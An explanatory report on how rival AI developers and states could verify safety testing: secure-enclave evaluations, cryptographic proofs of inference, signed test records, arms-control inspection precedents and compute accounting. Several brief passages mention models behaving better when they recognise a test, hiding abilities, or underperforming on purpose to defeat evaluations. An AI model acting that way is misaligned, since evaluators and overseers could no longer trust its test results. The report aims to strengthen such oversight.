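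In August 2026, Google announced the first such test in which both sides had real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single H100, with prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The industry group MLCommons supplied the prompts, which it had held in reserve so that no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the replies.

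Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate that protection slows the H100 by less than 5%, so the prototype's main weakness is largely gone for models that fit on one chip. Leading models are too large for that. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would fill at least 13 H100s, and Trask and colleagues leave spreading a protected test across many chips to future work.

Google was also more involved than a distrustful competitor would want. It owned the model, ran the computers and supplied the service that checked the attestations. Part of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and AVERI agreed to proceed without inspecting all of it. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal with a similar name, might help with private code, because a protected environment would inspect the source code and sign the verdict without disclosing the code.

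The exercise used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was already on sale, and was meant to keep test questions out of future training. It demonstrated a method a rival could use, but provided no evidence about how much testing Google did before release. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards. Those standards could eventually cover what a signed record should include.

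### Proofs that don't depend on the chip

A developer can also prove a test result mathematically. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for a model with secret weights. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them much as a hash does. It then proves, for each test question, that those weights gave the stated answer. These proofs are zero-knowledge, which means the verifier learns only that the claim is true.

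The method relies on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. A language model spends most of its effort multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Repeating the calculation takes about n³ multiplications. A verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and check whether

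A(Br) = Cr,

which takes about 3n². For n = 10,000, that is 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. If the verifier works with remainders after division by a prime number p, and C is wrong anywhere in that arithmetic, the check misses the error with a probability of at most 1/p. With a prime near 2 billion, that is one chance in 2 billion. Full proof systems extend this kind of random check to every step of the model, and the verifier never needs the weights.

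Producing the proof is the slow part. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one calculation by a model with 7 billion weights. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) still rated such proofs as needing research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them.

Two systems described in November 2026 are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens of work by a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents. Proving a test with 500 questions of that length would take about 13 hours and cost $32. Proving a 50-million-token hacking run would take about 13 days and cost $780, not counting the extra cost of proving long passages.

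Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Proving one such hacking run in pieces of 4,096 tokens would take more than half that number.

Anthropic's system, FlashProve, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it works on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for each token. One H100 proves about 111 tokens per second. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts the proving time per chip at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary eight-chip server needs to read the same text.

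FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof confirms only the next token. This suits multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter. At the reported speed, proving the answers to 500 such questions would take at most 77 minutes. But current models usually reason at length before answering, and a hacking test can involve thousands of steps.

Both systems' proofs also apply to a modified copy of the model. A proof needs exact arithmetic, but AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they schedule the work, so the developer converts the model to whole numbers. On one set of texts, Sable's copy of the 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Unless customers also get the whole-number version, a rival can verify only that the test was run on a slightly different model from the one released.

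Song proposes proving random samples of the original calculation instead. But with the default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the computing and still pass. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one run of a sampled method on a model with 70 billion weights, again using a converted copy.

### What a signed record could show about testing effort

Protected hardware looks more practical than proofs for long tests, provided the rival trusts the manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues' environment publishes only one overall result, but an auditor could have the test program report a few more facts. A signed record could then show:

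- **Which tests ran.** The hash of the test program and questions would match an entry on an agreed list. The rival wouldn't need to see the questions, though somebody it trusts would have to.
- **How many runs there were.** The program could count the tasks, the attempts at each and the tokens used.
- **Which weights it tested.** A rival could compare their hash with the one the developer filed to start a waiting period and with the one in customers' signed answers.
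- **When the test ran.** If an auditor sends its random number on 3 May and the result enters the public log on 9 May, the test took place between those dates.

This covers the range of automated tests and much of the computing time, but not staff time. The six days in the example are only an upper limit on how long the test took.

Genuine records can still mislead if the developer chooses which ones to publish. Trask and colleagues mention a leading lab that tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. A developer could likewise run a safety test on several checkpoints and publish only the safest-looking result. Filing the list of tests and the hash of the model in advance would make this harder, because a missing result would be noticeable.

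A test stopped early could also leave a trace. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the environment publishes an attestation when it starts. If that attestation also had to include the filed hash, an auditor who saw a start without a result would have reason to ask what happened. Some interruptions would be innocent crashes. The log of attestations would also have to belong to someone other than the developer. Even then, a developer could rehearse similar tests on its own machines without leaving a public record.

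### Tests that a signature can't vouch for

Much of the most valuable testing is red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults. In Anthropic's 16-hour crop-disease exercise, biologists read the model's answers and decided what to try next. A protected environment could run the model for such an exercise and count the questions, but the count wouldn't show how skilled the biologists were or how hard they tried. It also wouldn't measure the later work of fixing the faults they found.

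A signature is just as valid on a weak test as on a strong one. A developer that set a low token limit would get a genuine record of a misleadingly low score. The agreed list therefore has to specify token limits, tools and the number of attempts.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop a model from behaving better than usual when tested, since it can recognise the style of a test it has never seen. Signing the answers that customers receive would help a little, because outsiders could compare how the same weights behave in tests and in ordinary use. But the comparison could miss dangerous behaviour if it is rare, and it can't reveal an ability that the model hides everywhere.

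### What rival states would need

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) set three requirements for testing another country's models. The testers need the right model, both sides need to protect their secrets, and the test has to measure what it is meant to measure. For simple tests, they considered the first two requirements nearly solved in theory, but doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a determined government. They expected good tests to require long-term scientific work. Proving that testing was thorough enough to overcome deliberate underperformance might be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI.

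Matching hashes can show that a state tested and deployed the same model. Scher and Thiergart also suggest keeping a secure record of every change to a model, to show whether one version differs only slightly from another. This would provide the evidence needed to apply a rule that counts tests of an earlier checkpoint towards a later one if little training separates them. Such a record would be much harder to build than a record of one test, because the protection would have to cover training too.

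Test records don't cover a model that a state never submits. A state could put a weaker model through every agreed test and keep its best one secret. Scher and Thiergart propose that intelligence agencies look for economic or military signs of a much stronger model. But a state could probably hide the model's use in hacking or AI research, two of the uses a rival would fear most.

When states verify each other's tests, they have reason to distrust the chips. Nvidia did not design its protection to withstand advanced physical attacks, but a state under inspection controls the building where the chips are kept and can spend years studying them. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could sign false results. Amazon, Google, Intel and Nvidia, which supplied the protected hardware and cloud services for the 2025 prototype and Google's test, are also all American. A Chinese official would have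 to trust that none of them had helped the US government, while an American official would worry that Chinese engineers had tampered with chips in China.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the hardware it trusts. Suppose each side supplies one kind of chip, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each one. If both chips must report the same result, the chance of a forgery falls from 10% to 1%. But both chips hold the weights and the questions, so the chance of a leak rises from 10% to 19%. States that fear theft more than false results might refuse this arrangement.

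A zero-knowledge proof avoids this trade-off because each state can check it with its own software, whoever made the chips. A government might accept even 90 times the normal amount of computation for a short list of tests with brief answers. The two states would still have to agree on the questions and on how closely the whole-number copy must match the deployed model.

Other tests may need people on site, because evaluators sometimes have to retrain a model or examine its internal workings and can't write out every step for approval in advance. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could do this work in a data centre that both countries trust, or watch the developer's own staff run the tests. Inspectors could also repeat some tests through ordinary customer access after release. Greater access makes it easier for inspectors to steal information, and they may still struggle to tell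 whether the code they are shown is the code the developer runs.

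## Inspection under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

States have let foreign inspectors into missile bases, nuclear plants and chemical factories for decades, usually without revealing the designs kept there. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear verification system of each type had no known major failure, though weaker predecessors had missed several secret weapons programmes. Inspectors under these treaties mostly look for something that exists, such as a banned missile or a few kilograms of plutonium, whereas a rival worried about shortened testing has to detect that work was left out.

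### Inspectors at a missile plant's gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and still assembled a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked much like an SS-20 stage from outside. The treaty therefore let American inspectors watch the plant's gates continuously for 13 years (Reagan Library, 1987). Soviet inspectors did the same at a former missile-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

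Each side could post up to 30 inspectors, who stayed outside the plant. The inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, set out what happened at the main gate:

1. The plant declared in advance any shipment large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and stated whether it contained a missile of that size.
2. The inspectors could weigh and measure every departing vehicle. They let it go if it was too small or too light.
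3. If a vehicle was big enough but the plant said it held no such missile, the plant had to prove this.
4. If the plant said it did hold one, the inspectors could measure the canister and take an image of the contents. Eight times a year they could look inside.

This monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and that the treaty lapsed in August 2019. The inspectors had left Votkinsk long before the accusation. Baker tentatively thinks that American satellites and other remote methods did an adequate job without them.

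### Declarations and spot checks under New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Each side described its forces in detail, and the other checked a small part of the description. The first data were due within 45 days, with updates every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifying number. An inspector could have caught a false report by finding a missile that was missing from the database or listed at another base.

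Detailed declarations make lies easier to catch. Baker points out that if Russia reported only its total number of missiles, the United States would need to know about many Russian bases to disprove that total. If Russia reports the number at each base, a visit to one base can be enough.

Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. START I, the 1991 treaty it replaced, had allowed 28, but each of the newer inspections covered more, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. By February 2018 the two countries had carried out 252 inspections and exchanged more than 14,700 notifications, the Arms Control Association reported. The inspection total equals 18 a year by each side for seven years, so both seem to have used their full quota. New START also dropped the permanent inspectors at Votkinsk, reportedly because they were expensive and not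 very useful.

New START's verification system worked until political relations between the United States and Russia broke down. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. According to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START treaty*, Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and stopped sharing data in 2023, citing the war in Ukraine. The United States then withheld its own data in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That month, the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* reported that there were no binding limits on either arsenal and no active negotiations to set new ones.

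### Nuclear material and the time it takes to build a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material from civilian plants to make weapons. Governments declare how much material they have and where it is, and inspectors verify the accounts. How thoroughly they inspect depends on two definitions. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material needed for one weapon. The timeliness goal is how soon the IAEA aims to detect that this much is missing. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that this goal is based on the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

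| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

Baker cites critics who argue that a bomb could need only between an eighth and a half of these amounts, and that modern enrichment plants work too fast for the old deadlines.

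A treaty on safety testing would have to define the smallest omission that matters, such as skipping all the tests for one kind of weapon, and set a deadline for detecting it, ideally before release. The IAEA's shortest detection goal is one month, which is longer than the 15 days METR had to test o3.

For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion. Suppose a plant stores 100 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, and a state wants to steal 8 kg. If it empties four cans, a rough weighing is enough to identify an empty one, but inspectors must weigh 44 randomly chosen cans to have a 90% chance of finding one. If it takes 200 grams from each of 40 cans, inspectors need to test only five, but with instruments precise enough to detect the loss. The IAEA therefore makes quick measurements of many containers and careful measurements of a few.

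The IAEA's original inspection system covered only the sites that governments declared. Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret facilities, some of them next to buildings that inspectors visited, and outsiders learned how close only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location in countries that accept it. The IAEA still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

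The United States and China have never been subject to the full system, because the treaty that requires it exempts the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers. These countries accept checks only at selected facilities under voluntary agreements, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes. The American-Soviet treaties are therefore better evidence of what the leading AI powers might accept from each other.

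### Challenge inspections and managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any member can request a "challenge" inspection at any site, declared or not, in another member state, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The convention's organisation carries out the inspection unless three quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. Inspectors can't be citizens of either the accusing or the accused state, though the accuser may send an observer.

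Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the accused state learns the location of the site to be inspected at least 12 hours before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the landing, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and within 108 hours of the landing it must let the team in. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours.

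The accused state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through a procedure called managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict sample analysis to testing for particular chemicals. It can also limit how many buildings the inspectors enter, as long as the inspectors choose which ones. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is innocent, and the inspectors must report how much access they got and whether it was enough.

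This procedure would suit an AI company well. Inspectors could choose ten test records at random and read their dates, token counts and file hashes while the company covered the questions and answers. The timetable is less suitable, because the notice and the delay can add up to five days. Chemical residues often survive five days of cleaning, but an AI developer could use that time to run the tests it had skipped and backdate the results, unless it had to send each record to an outside timestamping service as the test finished.

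No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. A request is a public accusation, which may embarrass the accuser if the inspectors find nothing and invite a request in return. New START's inspections did not imply an accusation because both sides made them every year, whether or not they suspected a violation. Parties to an agreement on AI testing would probably use a yearly quota of inspections more than a right to request challenge inspections.

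### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors and requires no proof of compliance. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

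The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying. He changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. The false belief had helped to justify a real Soviet violation for years, and a developer that wrongly thinks its rivals have cut their safety testing could use that belief to justify cutting its own. The visit came too late to prevent the Soviet programme, but it shows that an honest country can gain a lot by letting a suspicious rival inspect its sites.

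### Confirming that an object is a warhead without seeing its design

Inspectors may need to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but its owner can't let them study the design. For warhead counts under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the contents, so that inspectors could count the objects underneath without seeing their exact shape.

An information barrier does something similar for more complicated measurements. A radiation detector measures the object inside a closed box, a simple computer compares the readings with agreed limits, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. Starting in 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices for material from dismantled weapons. A green light would mean that the container held more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium.

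Both sides have to trust the box. The owner worries that it will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch can turn on the green light. One remedy is for the owner to build ten identical boxes. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine apart. The owner keeps the box used for the measurement. If the owner rigged one box, there is only a 10% chance that the inspector picked it for the measurement. If the owner rigged two or more, the inspector is certain to take at least one of them apart.

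Protected environments that run AI tests and report only a score are also information barriers. To verify testing effort, a similar device could read a developer's private test records and show a green light if every agreed test had run on the filed checkpoint. However, the developer writes these records and could falsify them, whereas plutonium emits radiation whether or not its owner is honest. The green light would therefore be much more convincing if the records came from hardware that signs each test as it runs.

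### When the violation is missing work

An inspector can prove a violation by finding one banned missile, such as an SS-20, but no single discovery can prove that a developer skipped a biology test. Suspicion grows the longer inspectors search without finding a record of the test, but the developer can always say that the record is somewhere else.

An agreement could avoid this problem by making the developer prove that it did the work. It would list the tests, set a date for filing the records, and count any test without a record as not done. The INF Treaty used the same principle at the factory gate, where the plant had to show that a suspicious container held nothing prohibited. Similarly, the IAEA can report a country to the Security Council without proof of a bomb programme if it can't verify compliance, though Baker notes that it usually waits for clearer evidence.

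The INF Treaty required both sides to destroy their banned missiles and let each side check that the other had done this work. The owner announced each round of destruction at least 30 days ahead. An inspector from the other side recorded the number and type of items beforehand and watched the work, and then both sides confirmed in writing that it was complete. The instructions were so exact that the inspector hardly needed judgement. For example, the owner of a Pershing II launcher had to cut its chassis into two roughly equal pieces, at a point that was not a joint.

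Safety testing is harder to check this way because its quality varies so much. Inspectors can confirm that a launcher was cut in two without knowing how careful the workers were, but confirming that a two-week testing exercise took place doesn't show whether it was done well. An agreement could specify automated tests as exactly as the treaty specified the cuts, but not red-teaming, which depends on the testers' skill.

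### Tools that still work

Of the methods used in these treaties, **declarations** transfer best to AI testing. Even a false declaration is useful, according to Baker, because it commits the liar to details that may conflict with other evidence. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of barite, a mineral, to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. An AI developer that declares 40 tests, with a date, a checkpoint and a number of chip-hours for each, gives inspectors dozens of claims to compare with electricity bills, staff calendars and access logs. The developer should file the list before the tests start, as with signed test records.

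Resident inspectors are useful only where there is a point that every model must pass through before anyone uses it. Public release has one, because the company has to load a particular file onto the servers that customers use. An inspector there could check the file's hash against a complete set of test records without reading the weights or entering the research offices. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are well placed to do this. But internal use has no such point, because staff can start using a new checkpoint over the company's own network.

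Sampling may work better for tests than for plutonium. A developer that promised 100 tests could skip four of them or run 40 with a quarter of the promised tokens. IAEA inspectors weigh only a sample of the cans of plutonium because weighing takes labour, but a program can check within seconds whether all 100 test records exist. Inspectors can then examine five records chosen at random, which gives them a 93% chance of including at least one of the 40 weakened tests. Forged records would defeat both checks. The IAEA has a similar problem between visits, so it puts seals and cameras on stored material. The nearest equivalent for test records is a log outside the developer's control.

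A developer's refusal to allow inspection is evidence whatever it might be hiding, but it can be weak evidence. In January 2023 the United States declared that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). The State Department nevertheless thought that Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Russia had broken the rule on inspections, but it had reasons unrelated to hiding warheads.

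Refusing an inspection is stronger evidence of cheating when honest parties rarely refuse. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival skipped the agreed tests, and that a guilty rival would refuse an inspection 60% of the time. If an honest rival would also refuse 30% of the time, to protect its model, a refusal raises the government's estimate only to 33%. If managed access protects the model so well that an honest rival would refuse just 5% of the time, a refusal raises the estimate to 75%. Protecting the inspected party's secrets therefore also helps the inspectors, because honest parties then have less reason to refuse.

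### Doubts about the comparison

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. It adds that research into the inner workings of models might eventually provide one, but has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

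This objection, like Cotra's doubts about verifying safety claims, is strong against a treaty that requires models to be safe. It is weaker against one that requires developers to run certain tests, because running them uses computing time, which leaves physical traces in chips and electricity use.

Baker is more optimistic, but about the narrower question of whether states could verify rules on very large training runs with the help of mechanisms built into AI chips. Baker thinks the difficulties could become no worse than those nuclear inspectors overcame, if researchers first develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. Baker also lists ways in which AI is harder to verify. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can wipe off a wall, but AI leaves no known equivalent, and nuclear inspectors have never had to establish what a piece of software did.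 The research was mainly contract work for OpenAI's policy team.

Several proposals borrow from START I. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls it perhaps the closest precedent for limits on advanced AI. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would gather most AI chips into declared sites where inspectors could monitor them, much as START I inspectors visited declared missile bases. This approach is better suited to verifying a limit on AI development than a minimum amount of testing, because knowing where the chips are doesn't show whether anyone used them for safety tests.

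The nuclear systems also took a long time to build. The first American-Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. Inspectors arrived only with the INF Treaty, 16 years later. The IAEA began full inspections in the early 1970s but extended them to secret sites only about 20 years later, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear weapons program. AI developers release new models every few months, so states can't wait decades to correct a weak system. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that they can strengthen without negotiating a new treaty each time. For safety testing, they could begin by exchanging dated lists of planned and completed tests, under an agreement that already allows inspectors to request sample records later.

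## Accounting for computing time between rival states

Every automated safety test takes time on AI chips, and large numbers of AI chips are hard to hide. Two states that distrust each other could therefore account for their chips' time, much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. Baker and colleagues worked out how this might be done for large training runs and mass deployment. This accounting suits safety tests less well because they use a small share of a developer's chips.

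### What each state would declare

Each state would declare its large groups of AI chips and what it used them for. The other state would then have four claims to check:

- The declared jobs ran as described.
- Those jobs kept the rules. For instance, a deployed model passed the tests that the agreement requires.
- The known data centres ran no large undeclared jobs.
- The state has no hidden data centres.

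If all four claims are true, no large use of chips can have broken the agreement. A state that wants to cheat will choose the claim that is easiest to fake. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation of any of the first three but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the whole system has roughly a 30% chance of catching a careful cheat. That is less than the 40% needed for deterrence in the earlier $1 billion example.

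Baker and colleagues count chip time rather than electricity, which has too many other uses, or stored data and algorithms, which take up too little space to find.

A narrow claim needs fewer checks. If a state claims that it ran 40 specific tests on one model, the claim concerns only declared computing jobs, so the inspecting state doesn't have to search for hidden data centres. A claim that the state tested every model it uses is much harder to verify, because an untested model could be running at an undeclared site.

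Each of Baker and colleagues' six approaches, which they call layers, has a different weakness.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A signed record of every job | Current chips are probably too easy to hack |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Readings of power use, heat and electromagnetic emissions | Estimates of computing are imprecise |
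| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | A state can confine the secret to a few loyal people |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other state's consent | Third parties can't easily check it |

### Features built into the chips

Protected hardware can already sign a record of one test. The chip-based layer would extend this to everything a chip does. It relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, which might prevent a state from leaving a job out of its declaration. Inspectors would learn that the agreed tests ran and whether the developer had run them several times and declared only the best result.

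Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips could resist a hostile state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

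*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, rated power monitoring, cloud records and physical inspection as ready to use, but still listed job certificates and on-chip meters for counting operations among the methods that need more research. Most of the ready methods suit ordinary regulation, while those a treaty would need most are still in development.

### Recording the traffic between chips

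A large AI job runs on many chips that constantly exchange data. A network tap copies some of that data, and an inspector can compare the copy with what the declared job should have produced. Both states would examine the design of the taps. The taps could be fitted to existing computers and wouldn't depend on the chipmaker's honesty.

Taps between server racks do not record what chips within the same rack send each other. To record that traffic too, engineers would have to redesign proprietary parts that sit next to the chip or in the same package. The traffic must also be unencrypted, or the inspected state must share the key, which could make theft easier.

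Scher and Thiergart were hopeful about a related device, a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case and compares the chip's memory with the declared job. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. The April 2026 survey still listed such devices as needing research. Limited funding may be part of the reason, since Baker and colleagues mention only $4.1 million in grants for this work in 2024.

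A simpler design, proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), is a gateway at the edge of the data centre that would capture, hash and timestamp all traffic in and out. If an inspector later asked about a job, the state would have to produce data that matched the stored hashes, and nobody would need to look at the rest of the traffic.

A gateway that records dated hashes of the data entering and leaving a data centre could work well for safety tests. If the questions entered on 3 May and the answers left on 9 May, the gateway would hold a dated hash of each, and the developer couldn't rewrite a bad answer afterward. A test that ran entirely inside the data centre would leave no such record, so the agreement would have to require testers to send the questions in from outside. So far the gateway is only a schematic design.

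### What a power meter can't settle

Sensors outside the chip could reveal undeclared work if a declared job takes longer than it should, the chips draw more power than the job needs, or the detailed pattern of their emissions doesn't match the job. For the best precision, Baker and colleagues' approach would need one sensor per chip, which means millions of sensors. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

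Power looks like the most promising measurement because every operation uses energy. Over any period,

E = r × C + E₀,

where E is the total energy, C the number of operations, r the average energy per operation, and E₀ the energy for everything else, such as cooling. The inspector measures E and wants to know C, but r can vary a great deal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on Nvidia's A100 chip and got values from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format in which the chip calculates.

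Even within a single common format, r ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the inspector knows the format and has subtracted E₀ exactly, leaving 2.19 joules, the chip could have done anywhere from 1 trillion to nearly 2 trillion operations.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work could escape notice, as a share of all the work the machine could do in the declared format. When inspectors have only a power meter and the declared format, the answer lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The lower figure comes from an actual demonstration. The upper one can exceed 1 because the chip does more operations per second in some formats than in others. Inspectors who know more can lower the upper limit:

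| What inspectors know or assume, added step by step | Upper limit on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy that the declared work needs, from running it again | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles one of two AI jobs that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so E₀ is better known | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work lowers the limit to 0.34 only if inspectors also know the chip's clock speed, which nobody yet has a usable way to check from outside. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1. All the figures come from one model of chip, and the researchers don't extend them to a whole data centre, where a state could also choose how to spread its work.

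The paper by Kimpson and colleagues concerns work done beyond what was declared. A rival worried about shortened testing has the opposite problem, that some declared tests may not have been run. A power meter is even less useful for this. It can't confirm that the declared work ran, so Kimpson and colleagues assume that it did.

Other researchers are trying to identify the kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from a newer Nvidia chip, the H200, recorded during training, ordinary use of models and non-AI work. Some of the recordings contain training hidden within declared use. A method that detects hidden training would be valuable for a treaty that limits training. It probably wouldn't help much with safety tests, because a chip does the same kind of work whether it is answering a tester's question or a customer's.

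### Tests are too small to show up in the totals

To illustrate the problem of scale, suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and an agreement gives it 20 days to test a new model.

- In 20 days, the chips provide 100,000 × 24 × 20 = 48 million chip-hours.
- The tests keep 500 chips busy throughout, which takes 500 × 24 × 20 = 240,000 chip-hours.
- The tests therefore use 0.5% of the total.

A 3% error in the inspectors' estimate of the total would be 1.44 million chip-hours, six times as much as the tests used, so the inspectors couldn't tell from the estimate if the developer had skipped every test. Better sensors wouldn't solve this, because a developer that skipped the tests would probably use the 500 chips for other work, leaving the total unchanged.

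Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and they expect that smaller uses could go undetected within the error of analog sensors. Even 2,000 chips running for 60 days would use 2.88 million chip-hours, 12 times as much as the tests in the example. The researchers think chip features and network taps might verify smaller uses, because these record the work itself.

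Totals are more useful for finding a large secret deployment. If the same developer ran an untested model on 20,000 chips, that would take 20% of its chip-hours, far more than a 3% error could hide. But a 3% error is optimistic for a power meter. If Kimpson and colleagues' lowest figure of 0.41 held for a whole data centre, a meter alone couldn't rule out even a deployment this large.

Billing records are more exact, at least when the developer rents its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that cloud companies calculate how much computing each customer uses by multiplying a chip's peak speed, the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of chips. If 500 chips can each do 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% of that speed, 20 days of testing takes about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, or about 0.35% of the 10^26-operation threshold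 for California's rules on large models.

A separate line on the bill for those 500 chips would show that the developer had rented them, but not that it had used them for testing. The paper proposes these reports for enforcing American export rules, with filings twice a year, so they would also arrive too late to affect most releases. Between rival states, the government under suspicion could also order the cloud company to change the bill.

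### Running part of the tests again

Inspectors can get much better evidence by taking a declared test and running part of it again. Baker and colleagues propose this for both training and everyday use of models. For a safety test, it could work as follows:

1. As each part of the test finishes, the developer files a hash of the record with an outside timestamping service. The record contains the questions, the model's full answers and the hash of the weights.
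2. After the last part, the inspectors choose some parts at random.
3. The developer sends the weights and the chosen records to a small group of computers that both states trust.
4. Those computers check that the weights match the filed hash and that they produce the recorded answers.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

The developer can't choose which parts the inspectors will check, and it can't change the records after learning the choice. Inspectors can also trust the token counts in the records, so they can tell whether the model had enough tokens to show what it could do.

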